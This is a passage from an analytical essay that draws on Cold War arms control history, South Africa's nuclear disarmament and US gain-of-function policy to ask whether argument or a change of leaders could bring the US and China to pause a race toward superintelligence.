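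Economic decline doesn't explain the timing very well. The economy was already in trouble under Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, and neither tried anything similar, although both were ill and ruled only briefly. English's side has a harder time showing that Gorbachev would have listened to the reformers if the old policy had been working. Most plausibly, decline created demand for new ideas, turnover brought in a leader willing to consider them, and the scientists and advisers influenced what he chose.

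The first of those conditions is missing from the AI race. A government that believes it is winning has much less reason than Gorbachev had to look for a way out. Evangelista's account is more encouraging about China, where it would also be hard for foreign arguments to reach top leaders, but they could have a large effect if they did.

### South Africa's bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered an end to the programme in February 1990. South Africa dismantled the bombs, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and admitted in March 1993 that it had built them.

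De Klerk later said he had never been enthusiastic about the weapons, so he was probably not a convert. He also had other reasons to give them up. Cuban troops were leaving Angola under an agreement of December 1988, the Soviet threat in the region was fading, and he wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Many observers suspect that his government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a future government led by the African National Congress.

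His predecessor, P. W. Botha, kept the bombs after the agreement on Angola. This is weak evidence that the new leader mattered, because Botha had little time to react. He had a stroke within weeks of the agreement and was out of office by August 1989. Nobody can say whether a healthy Botha would have reached the same decision a year or two later.

South Africa also shows that secrecy can help a leader end a programme, although secrecy shielded the Soviet biological weapons programme from outside criticism. The South African nuclear programme was small, and hardly any voters or legislators knew about it, so de Klerk did not have to defend his decision in public until the bombs had been dismantled. A president who tried to halt commercial AI development would face opposition from shareholders and legal challenges from the first day.

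De Klerk and Gorbachev both came from the same ruling party as their predecessors, so a researcher who counted only changes of party would have had no reason to expect anything unusual from either. The statistical studies describe averages, and these two cases suggest that an average can hide a few very large changes that depended on the individual leader. This matters for China, where the next leader will almost certainly come from the Communist Party.

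### Two hawks who changed

Ronald Reagan is the usual example of a leader who converted in office. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a plan for defences against nuclear missiles. In January 1984 he gave a speech about the two countries' shared interest in avoiding war and reducing their arsenals. Gorbachev took power 14 months later, so he cannot have caused the change.

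Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that events in the autumn of 1983 frightened Reagan. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. Officials also briefed him on American plans for nuclear war. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Washington later received reports that some Soviet officials had feared it was cover for a real attack. Reagan wrote that the Soviet leaders seemed so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one.

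If Fischer is right, part of what changed was Reagan's assumption that Soviet leaders knew the United States was peaceful. Jervis found the same mistake in Connally and Acheson in 1949. Vivid experiences seem to have taught Reagan otherwise, as Yarhi-Milo's work on leaders would predict, and a film probably influenced him more than any technical report did.

Other historians see less of a conversion. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had always said he would negotiate once the United States had rebuilt its strength. By 1984 much of the build-up was under way. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had been pressing for talks, and an election was coming in which voters worried about war. These explanations can all be partly true. Reagan's tone clearly changed, but it is harder to show that he wanted something in 1984 that he had not wanted in 1982.

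Reagan's change also achieved little while it was one-sided. The Soviet Union had walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles in November 1983, and its leadership was old and suspicious. Reagan had become willing to cooperate, but the treaty came only after turnover in Moscow gave him a leader he could negotiate with.

Shimon Peres, the Israeli politician, took much longer to change and waited longer for results. In the 1950s he helped obtain the French reactor on which Israel's nuclear programme depended, and as defence minister in the 1970s he supported some of the early settlements in the West Bank. By the 1980s he favoured giving up territory for peace. Guy Ziv's *Why Hawks Become Doves* (2014) attributes this change partly to Peres being more open to new information than his rival Yitzhak Shamir, who saw much the same events and hardly changed his views.

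In April 1987 Peres, then foreign minister, reached a secret agreement with King Hussein of Jordan on an international peace conference. Shamir, the prime minister, blocked it. Israeli policy changed only after Shamir lost the election of 1992 and Peres returned as foreign minister under Yitzhak Rabin. The first Oslo agreement with the Palestinians followed in September 1993. Peres's conversion eventually mattered a great deal, but for years it had no effect because an unconvinced prime minister outranked him. A converted official in Washington or Beijing could be overruled in the same way.

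### Why hawks can sell restraint

Reagan was better placed to win Senate support for arms control than a lifelong campaigner against nuclear weapons would have been. The Senate approved his missile treaty by 93 votes to 5. It never voted on President Carter's last arms control treaty, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a major reason for that.

Kenneth Schultz analysed this advantage in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005). Voters often cannot judge whether a rival deserves trust, so they look at who is proposing the deal. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that a concession is wise. A dove would make it 90 percent of the time if it is wise and 60 percent of the time if it is not. A hawk would make it 40 percent of the time if it is wise and 5 percent of the time if it is not. When voters see a concession, the chance that it is wise becomes

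- 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60 percent if it comes from the dove, and
- 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05) = 89 percent if it comes from the hawk.

The figures are invented, but as with the superhuman persuader, a recommendation is weak evidence if it would have been made anyway.

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the theory in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) by asking Americans to judge the foreign policy of hypothetical presidents. Respondents were more willing to approve of conciliation from a president with a hawkish reputation than from one with a dovish reputation. The results fit the theory, though a survey about hypothetical presidents is a modest test of it.

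A president who has promised to win the AI race would therefore be well placed to build support for a pause. If Trump came to want one, he could probably persuade sceptical Republicans more easily than a Democrat could. In the example, though, the hawk makes a wise concession less than half as often as the dove, so waiting for a hawk to change may take too long. A rival may also find the hawk harder to believe, since Beijing would weigh Trump's sudden offer to stop against years of his speeches about American dominance.

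### Why new leaders may act tough first

Turnover can also make a leader's first years more dangerous. In *The Turnover Trap* (2007), Scott Wolford models a leader who takes office without a reputation abroad. Rivals do not know how much the new leader would fight for, so they have a reason to find out. The leader can foresee this and knows that an early concession will invite more demands, so even a fairly moderate leader may take a hard line at the start.

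New leaders have the least to defend and may be the most open to an argument in private, as Gorbachev apparently was and as the results for newly elected Danish councillors weakly suggest. But they may also be under the most pressure to look firm in public. Someone who persuades a president in the first month might have to wait a year or two for the policy, unless the rival moves first or the president can start with a step that does not look weak.

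Gorbachev's example shows that a leader can resist the pressure. He announced a halt to Soviet nuclear tests less than five months after taking office. But he kept Soviet troops in Afghanistan for almost four more years, so he was not conciliatory on every issue at once.

### Gain-of-function research after Covid

People who doubt that governments will restrain AI often point to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses or other organisms new abilities, some of which could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Covid killed millions of people, and some intelligence agencies and scientists suspect that it escaped from a laboratory. The doubters argue that if governments did not restrict such experiments even after that, they are unlikely to restrict AI because of a disaster that has not happened yet.

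This claim is wrong about the United States. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until the government had a new policy. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years.

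Some restrictions came before the change of administration, although the order followed it by less than four months and so looks like a result of turnover. The Obama administration paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014. Trump's first administration lifted that pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. The Biden administration barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding in 2023, and in May 2024 it issued stricter rules for research on dangerous pathogens, due to take effect in May 2025.

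Trump was also president both when the pause ended and when the new one began. The coalition around him had changed most. By 2025 many of his supporters blamed Covid on reckless scientists and on China, and he had given senior health posts to people who shared much of that anger. This resembles Karol's account of how politicians adapt to new groups in their party. It is hard to tell how much Trump's own assessment of the risk had changed, and the order did not depend on settling where Covid came from.

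The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the new policy, but the office missed that deadline in September 2025. Without clear rules, agencies and scientists argued about which experiments counted as dangerous. Under the order, the suspension lasts at least until the policy is complete, so its eventual strength depends on what officials write. The order also left privately funded research largely to a later strategy.

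The comparison partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. A government can restrict risky research after years of apparent indifference, and new leaders can make this happen quickly. But no government expected enhanced viruses to decide which country would dominate the world, and the research did not support an industry worth trillions of dollars. The American restrictions also followed a pandemic. If governments delayed as long after a loss of control over AI, nobody might be able to impose restrictions.

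### What the calendar allows

Turnover can change the values behind a decision, which argument does badly. An election can replace an official who would rather risk extinction than lose to China with someone who would not. It can equally well do the reverse, so relying on turnover means accepting the risk of a worse successor.

The scheduled opportunities are few:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
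| January 2027 | A new US Congress meets |
| Autumn 2027 | The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its next congress |
| January 2029 | The next US president takes office |

The new Congress may matter sooner than the presidency. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, October 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control. Congress can hold hearings, withhold money and demand documents, but it cannot easily force a halt if the president opposes one, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Legislators who object to a data centre's electricity use may also have no interest in the risk of losing control of AI.

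The Constitution prevents Trump from winning another term, so the United States will have a new president by January 2029. The successor could still be a Republican with much the same supporters and the same policy. Restraint would take time even under a sympathetic president. Gorbachev signed his first major arms treaty with the United States two years and nine months after taking power. A president who took office in January 2029 and moved at that speed would sign a comparable treaty in October 2031.

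China has even fewer scheduled opportunities for a change of leader. Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in October 2022, after the government had removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and he has no obvious successor. If he stays on in 2027, the next scheduled change would be in 2032. An unexpected change could come at any time, and research on autocracies suggests that it could shift policy sharply if it brought a different group to power. Outsiders can do almost nothing to cause such a change, and trying would probably destroy whatever trust a joint halt needed.

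If superintelligence is ten or fifteen years away, both countries will probably have new leaders before it arrives. If it is two years away, most of the people deciding will already be in office, and policy can change only if they change their minds. Even with more time, turnover has to bring in leaders who favour restraint in both countries. If each new leader had a 30 percent chance of supporting a halt, and the two chances were independent, the chance that both would support it would be only 9 percent.

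A halt would then have to survive later turnover. As Leeds says in Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*, other countries cooperate only if they believe that the next government will not abandon the relationship. If each new president had a 30 percent chance of cancelling a halt, it would survive three changes of president only about a third of the time:

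0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34.

Support from both parties would improve those odds, and would require converting some people whom an election is unlikely to remove.

Persuading future office-holders could combine the advantages of turnover and conversion. The candidates for 2028 will choose their advisers and make their first promises about AI well before anyone votes. Someone who takes the danger seriously before making those promises has no record to disown, and can enter office with a policy and the people to carry it out. The same is true of younger Chinese officials and the scientists who advise them, though it is much harder to know which of them will gain influence.

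## Weapons programmes that went ahead despite expert warnings

Between 1944 and 1961, scientists who had worked on nuclear weapons warned the American, British and Soviet governments about where the work was leading, but the governments went ahead. Leaders made most of these decisions themselves, whereas agencies and contractors did much to keep MIRVs and Soviet biological weapons going. Some leaders thought the warnings were wrong (a failure of belief), while others accepted them but saw better reasons to continue (a failure of incentive).

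### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the American and British bomb project had got. He expected a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union after the war unless the allies agreed on controls first. *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950) quotes his wartime memoranda, in which he warned that any temporary advantage might leave the world permanently insecure. He wanted every major industrial and military plant to be open to international inspection. He also wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready, because a later offer would look like coercion.

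Senior British officials agreed with Bohr. In *Britain and Hiroshima*, Hymans (2009) found from British archives that Sir John Anderson, who ran Britain's side of the project, had probably prompted Bohr to think about the problem. On 21 March 1944 Anderson told Churchill that the long-run choice was between international control and an arms race with the Soviet Union, and asked to brief the cabinet and the military chiefs. Churchill wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin and refused.

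Anderson then hoped that Bohr's fame would help persuade Churchill, since his own memoranda had failed to. Bohr got half an hour with Churchill on 16 May, but Churchill kept interrupting to discuss other matters with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell. When Bohr asked whether he could write to him instead, Churchill said he would be honoured to receive a letter, "but not about politics".

Roosevelt was much more polite. Bohr met him on 26 August and came away believing that the president sympathised. Less than a month later, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret memorandum, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code words for the bomb project. They made three decisions:

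- They rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. Once a bomb was ready, they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration".
- American and British collaboration would continue after the war.
- Officials would look into Bohr's activities and make sure he leaked nothing, particularly to the Russians.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the bomb, explained in lectures abridged in The New York Review of Books that Bohr wanted to approach Stalin privately first, and to tell the world only if that made progress. Oppenheimer thought Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood the proposal they rejected. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) shows how garbled the idea had become. Vannevar Bush, one of Roosevelt's main science advisers, believed that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and then keep the peace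 through Anglo-American control. Roosevelt mostly wanted to know whether Bohr could be trusted with secrets.

Bohr was a poor advocate. The president of the Royal Society worried about his vagueness and "inarticulate whisper", and insisted he prepare a short summary. An AI would have explained the proposal far better, but Churchill had also turned down Anderson, who had put the same case to him clearly and in writing.

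Hymans thinks Churchill didn't grasp what the bomb was. In 1941 he had approved the British project, remarking that he was quite content with existing explosives. On 22 July 1945 he read the full report of the first test and finally believed what Anderson had told him about the bomb's importance, which made him want the advantage more. He dropped his objection to telling the Russians, but only because he now wanted to use the bomb as an argument in negotiations with them. The head of the British army recorded him boasting that Britain and America could now threaten to blot out Moscow.

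Other historians, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, think Churchill had seen the bomb's value against the Soviet Union years earlier. In a March 1945 draft, he wrote that even a six-month lead would matter in a showdown with Russia. Hymans gives the draft little weight because Churchill cut the strongest claims before sending the final version. If Sherwin and Bernstein are right, Churchill's incentives were the obstacle from the start. On either account, explaining the bomb's power better would probably not have produced the policy Bohr wanted.

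Nobody knows how Stalin would have responded to an early approach from the Allies. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946, but that was after Hiroshima, in the conditions Bohr had hoped to avoid. Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, so an early approach would have revealed little to him. But it is hard to imagine him opening Soviet factories to foreign inspectors.

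### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory made a similar case to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and his advisory committee on atomic policy. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Scientists abroad know the basic physics, so secrecy can protect the United States for only a few years.
2. The United States cannot monopolise uranium, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly has some.
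3. A larger stock of bombs does not prevent a surprise attack, and American industry and population are crowded into a few cities.
4. So the country's safety depends on an international agreement with real inspection.
5. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy much of the trust such an agreement needs.

The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. For officials who thought an agreement was hopeless, it also made an argument that did not depend on trusting anyone. It argued that if a race was inevitable, the United States should delay revealing that the bomb worked, because other countries would start racing in earnest the morning after.

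James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Stimson, but one of Stimson's aides put him off with a false excuse, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Four physicists who advised Stimson's committee, including Oppenheimer, discussed the report and replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. On 21 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning.

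The Franck Report was meant to prevent an arms race in the 1950s, while the Interim Committee was trying to end a war in which people were dying every day. Because their aims differed, the scientists and the committee could have agreed on every fact about the bomb and still disagreed about what to do with it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) concludes that neither the physicists nor the committee seriously considered the report's proposals on international control. Oppenheimer, however, recalled that the physicists had recommended talking to the allies about the future before using the bomb, and that the committee had agreed Truman should raise it with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. At Potsdam, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned casually that the United States had a powerful new weapon. By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck with it. The committee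 had approved part of the scientists' case, but Truman conveyed almost none of it to Stalin.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, wanted to respond by building the "super", or hydrogen bomb. It would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms and could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build it.

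None of the eight advisers at the meeting supported one. The General Advisory Committee (1949) was not opposed to nuclear weapons, and its report also called for more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield. Its members objected to the super because its power had no upper limit, so using it would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale. They disagreed about what the United States should promise:

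- Six members, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, thought the country should never build the super, whatever the Soviet Union did. American restraint would set an example. If the Soviet Union attacked with a super anyway, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.
- Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to condemn the weapon and invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test.

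Equally serious physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, disagreed with the experts who opposed the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent Truman a 5,000-word case for building it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building one.

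McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked Dean Acheson, his secretary of state, and two other officials for a recommendation. The prospect of the bomb depressed Acheson, as it did Oppenheimer and Conant, and he discussed it with both men. But he could not see why the Soviet Union would follow an American example of restraint, and Bundy found that neither man ever gave solid reasons for thinking it would. Their advice depended partly on a forecast about Stalin, and their expertise on the bomb gave them no special authority there.

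Acheson and his two colleagues met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". This account comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson, so the wording may not be exact. Truman had already decided by 19 January that the Joint Chiefs' case made sense.

Truman's formal order on the hydrogen bomb was cautious. In a letter of 31 January 1950, now in the Papers of Harry S Truman, he told the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. He told the public only that work on it would continue. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

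There is little sign that Truman or Acheson thought the hydrogen bomb less terrible than the scientists did, so this looks mainly like a failure of incentive at the third step from argument to policy, trusting the rival. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, but he also needed to know whether they would build it if the United States offered to stop. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a way to find out, but Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to develop the idea or presented it to Truman as a separate option.

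Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he saw, building the weapon or giving it up alone. He gives several reasons why Truman saw no third option. The advisers obeyed an order to keep their report secret, while supporters of the bomb lobbied hard. Truman wanted to decide quickly, before the public debate grew. Oppenheimer may also have become so opposed to the other side that he didn't look for a compromise. As late as 21 October, Oppenheimer thought the United States could not avoid exploring the super, but about a week later he opposed developing it at all.

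Vannevar Bush made one more attempt in 1952, when he privately urged the US government to postpone the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, arguing that a test ban would be worth much less afterwards. He reached Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who would not try to change the plan. The test went ahead on 1 November.

### Whether Moscow would have held back

The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was further along in January 1950 than most people in Washington knew. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how the Soviet government set up a group under the physicist Igor Tamm in 1948 to study the weapon. One member, Andrei Sakharov, had proposed a workable design by the end of that year. So Soviet scientists were already working on the bomb when Oppenheimer's committee met.

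Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building the hydrogen bomb. He thought that if the Americans had given it up, Soviet leaders would have seen a trick or a sign of weakness, and gone ahead either way. Sakharov was then a junior scientist with no part in Stalin's decisions, but his view fits the archival evidence that the Soviet programme started early.

On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government ordered its scientists to build and test a hydrogen bomb, according to a 1996 history of both programmes by German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist. The announcement may have hurried a decision that was coming anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence that silence from Washington would have prevented it.

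The majority's plan to lead by example would therefore probably have failed. The proposal by Fermi and Rabi is harder to judge, because it did not depend on Stalin's goodwill. If the Soviet Union had signed the pledge and then tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States would probably have found out and could have started its own programme. Stalin might still have refused to sign, because he had at most a handful of atomic bombs against well over a hundred American ones, and a ban on hydrogen bombs would have left him behind.

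Waiting would also have been less dangerous than Strauss claimed. He thought the United States would not have had time to catch up if it had begun only after a Soviet test. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later compared the actual tests and concluded that it would have had plenty. The first Soviet device, in August 1953, was no more powerful than an ordinary fission bomb that the United States had tested nine months earlier. Bundy accepts this but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet breakthrough.

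### Sakharov and Khrushchev

By 1961 Sakharov was one of the most important designers of Soviet hydrogen bombs. He had also become worried about fallout. He had calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people by slightly increasing disease over many generations. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban.

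On 10 July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of leading scientists that Soviet tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note. According to Sakharov's memoirs, he argued in it that new tests would help the Americans more than the Soviet Union and would endanger the test ban talks, disarmament and peace. He did not mention fallout. He was appealing to strategic interest, which Khrushchev cared about.

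Khrushchev answered Sakharov at the dinner that followed, in front of the other guests. *Responsibility of the Scientist*, on sakharov.space, recounts that he told Sakharov not to instruct the leadership in politics and said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Nothing in the reply suggests Khrushchev had ever been undecided, though Sakharov might have done better in private a month earlier, before Khrushchev had announced his decision.

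Khrushchev gave foreign leaders a different reason. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961) summarises a meeting on 6 September at which he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that Western threats had made the tests necessary. The Berlin crisis was at its height, and East Germany had begun building the wall in August. The next day Nehru asked whether very large explosions would make the air dangerously radioactive.

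On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of 50 megatons, the largest ever. On Sakharov's estimate, that one test would eventually kill

50 × 10,000 = 500,000 people.

The figure is based on the assumption that even tiny doses of radiation do harm in proportion to their size, which scientists still debate. The deaths would also be spread across the world and over a very long time, so nobody could identify the victims.

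Sakharov's warning about fallout clearly failed to stop the tests because of Khrushchev's incentives. In the memoirs he dictated in retirement, Khrushchev praised Sakharov's moral seriousness and said he had sympathised with him, but that he was responsible for the country's security and had no right to cancel the tests. He may have been kinder to Sakharov in retirement than he was in 1961, but he didn't claim at either time that Sakharov was wrong about fallout.

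A year later Sakharov again failed, this time to persuade the bureaucracy. Two rival laboratories had designed nearly identical bombs, and he tried to stop the second test because it would add fallout for no purpose. Officials secretly moved the test forward so that he could not interfere. He had more success in 1963, when he helped persuade Khrushchev to accept a ban on atmospheric tests.

Sakharov's arguments eventually led the Soviet authorities to declare him politically unreliable and remove him from secret work in 1968. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing where the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Both men had come to look like security risks, as Bohr had. Other scientists presumably noticed, and some may have kept similar doubts to themselves.

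### How accurate the warnings were

Experts are more persuasive if they have been right before. These scientists had a mixed record:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Franck group, 1945: other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start | The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima |
| Franck group, 1945: the first bombs might not be enough to make Japan give up | Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, though historians disagree about how much was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet attack |
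| Advisory committee, 1949: a better than even chance of an American hydrogen bomb within five years | The United States tested one after three years |
| Committee majority, 1949: far from certain that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years | The Soviet Union tested an early type after four years and a far more powerful one after six |
| Fermi and Rabi, 1949: other countries could probably detect a test | The United States detected the Soviet test of 1953 |

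The experts judged the physics and the broad prospect of an arms race well, but they were less accurate about how the Soviet Union and Japan would behave. The Franck group was, however, careful to express doubt about Japan. Truman was right to want a second opinion about the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs were more accurate about Soviet plans than the committee's majority, even if they exaggerated what would follow.

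Expert opinion depended on the state of the technology. In 1949, experts opposed the hydrogen bomb partly because it might not work. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and several opponents, including Oppenheimer, stopped resisting. An AI researcher who tells a government that superintelligence is both dangerous and a long way off may lose the government's attention if the second claim turns out to be wrong.

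### What three failures can prove

These cases cannot show how often expert warnings fail. Suppose warnings succeed half the time. The chance that three cases chosen at random would all be failures is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent,

so three failures would be some evidence that the true success rate is lower. But these cases are famous because the warnings failed and an arms race followed. If someone selects cases for that reason, all three will be failures whatever the success rate is. Weapons that governments quietly dropped on scientists' advice attract fewer books.

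The cases are not independent, because many of them involve Churchill, Stalin, the Cold War and the same scientists. Oppenheimer and Fermi helped write the reply to the Franck Report in 1945 and opposed the hydrogen bomb four years later. Glenn Seaborg signed the Franck Report, but before the 1949 meeting on the hydrogen bomb, which he missed, he wrote to Oppenheimer that he could not bring himself to oppose the new weapon. If Stalin had died in 1944, or if one or two of these physicists had been more skilled at politics, several of the outcomes might have changed together.

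These cases show how a good argument can fail. The scientists of 1944 and 1949 also lacked proof. In May 1944 nobody had exploded an atomic bomb, and in 1949 the advisory committee admitted that only a full test could show whether a hydrogen bomb would work. Churchill's reaction to the first atomic test suggests that proof would have ended his disbelief without making him more willing to accept control. In 1961, when everyone knew what hydrogen bombs could do, Khrushchev still refused to stop testing.

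### Weapons that threaten others

Nuclear weapons differ from superintelligence in whom they threaten. An atomic bomb in an American bunker was dangerous mainly to America's enemies. The Franck Report warned of a danger to American cities, but that danger was years away and would come from other countries' bombs. A leader could reasonably think that an American bomb was the best protection against a Soviet one.

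That reasoning works much less well for a technology that may escape its builder's control. Suppose that the United States and China would each finish a superintelligence, that each system has an independent 15 percent chance of escaping control, and that an escape would be a disaster for both countries. If only China builds one, the risk is 15 percent. If both do, it is

1 − 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 28 percent.

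Building a second system nearly doubles the risk to everyone, including the United States. If a president asked whether the Chinese could build such a system and the answer was yes, that would be a reason to try to stop both programmes. It would justify an American programme only if winning was valuable enough to outweigh the extra risk, or if the American system could prevent the Chinese one from doing harm.

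In 1942 Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Compton responded that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. Safety did not conflict with winning the war in this case, since a bomb that burned the air would have been useless to both sides. The physicists calculated that the reaction would almost certainly die out, and carried on. The episode suggests that builders take threats to themselves seriously, but the physicists could settle the question with a calculation, and nobody has a comparable one for superintelligence.

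Churchill's later career also suggests that personal danger matters. Graham Farmelo's *Churchill and the Bomb*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, describes how Churchill read in February 1954 about the destructive power of the hydrogen bomb, which both superpowers would soon have. He had once scolded Bohr, but he spent his last months in office urging American and Soviet leaders to meet him and reduce the risk of war. By then he thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and Britain was a small, crowded island within reach of Soviet bombers.

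Nuclear fallout is a less encouraging comparison. Khrushchev tested weapons even though the fallout landed on Soviet citizens as well as foreigners, because the harm to any one person was tiny and the pressure over Berlin was immediate. A leader who thinks loss of control of AI is unlikely or decades away could treat that risk the same way. Such a leader may also be harder to convince than Churchill, who could read a report of a real explosion.

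## Cases in which argument helped change strategic policy

Governments have sometimes adopted the restraint that experts argued for. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, and China signed a ban on nuclear tests in 1996. These cases are famous because they ended in restraint, so they, like the famous failures, cannot show how often argument works.

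It is also easy to give argument too much credit. Suppose a government had a 60 percent chance of giving up a weapon anyway, and a good argument raised it to 80 percent. The argument added 20 percentage points, but a historian would see only a good argument followed by success. Nobody can measure such chances, but some of these governments kept a similar weapon at the same time, which gives a rough idea of what argument could do by itself.

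### Nixon and biological weapons

In the summer of 1963, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, took a temporary job at the US arms control agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at the age of 94, he recalls asking a colonel why the army made anthrax there. The colonel said it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop, and his argument went roughly like this:

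1. The United States can afford nuclear weapons, and most countries cannot.
2. Germ weapons could kill huge numbers of people for far less money.
3. If the United States develops them, other countries are more likely to want them and to get them.
4. So the programme would weaken the United States, whatever the Soviet Union did.

The argument appealed only to American self-interest, and Meselson considered it irrefutable. For six years it had very little effect. The head of the arms control agency suggested that the White House look into the matter, but McGeorge Bundy, then the national security adviser, replied that his staff were too busy.

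By 1969 the government had more reason to listen. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of the American programme, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. The new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of the whole policy.

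Meselson also now had a friend in the White House. He and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had eaten lunch in the same building at Harvard and kept each other company through their divorces. Shortly before Nixon took office, they ran into each other at Boston airport, and Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed on to Nixon. Kissinger told Meselson it made a big impression.

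In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign policy for the president, summarised the review. They found that the country had no coherent policy on biological weapons and little use for them. The weapons were unreliable and hard to control. An attack could go unnoticed for so long that retaliating in kind would probably achieve nothing, and in an all-out nuclear war biological weapons would add little to the destruction. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to limit the programme to defensive research.

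Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November. Meselson told John Rezek of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Nixon hesitated little once the question reached him. By his account, the memorandum prepared for Nixon gave two main reasons for renouncing them: the United States already had more reliable weapons for all its major military needs, and keeping the programme would undermine its efforts to stop other countries from getting germ weapons. Meselson had been making essentially the second argument since 1963.

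The same review covered chemical weapons and tear gas, and scientists achieved less against the weapons that were more useful. Meselson and others had campaigned against chemical weapons too, and in 1967 about 5,000 scientists signed a petition objecting to their use in Vietnam. Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept a stockpile for retaliation. Nerve gas had a plausible use in Europe, because it would force Soviet troops to fight in the same cumbersome protective clothing as the troops they had gassed. American forces were already using tear gas in Vietnam, and Nixon did not give it up.

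Argument probably made the most difference in a smaller decision a few months later. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, and chemists can make some of them without the organism. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins however they were made. As a compromise, Kissinger proposed banning only those taken from organisms. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) urged him to treat all toxins like germs, since the country would lose nothing important. In February 1970 Nixon chose the complete ban.

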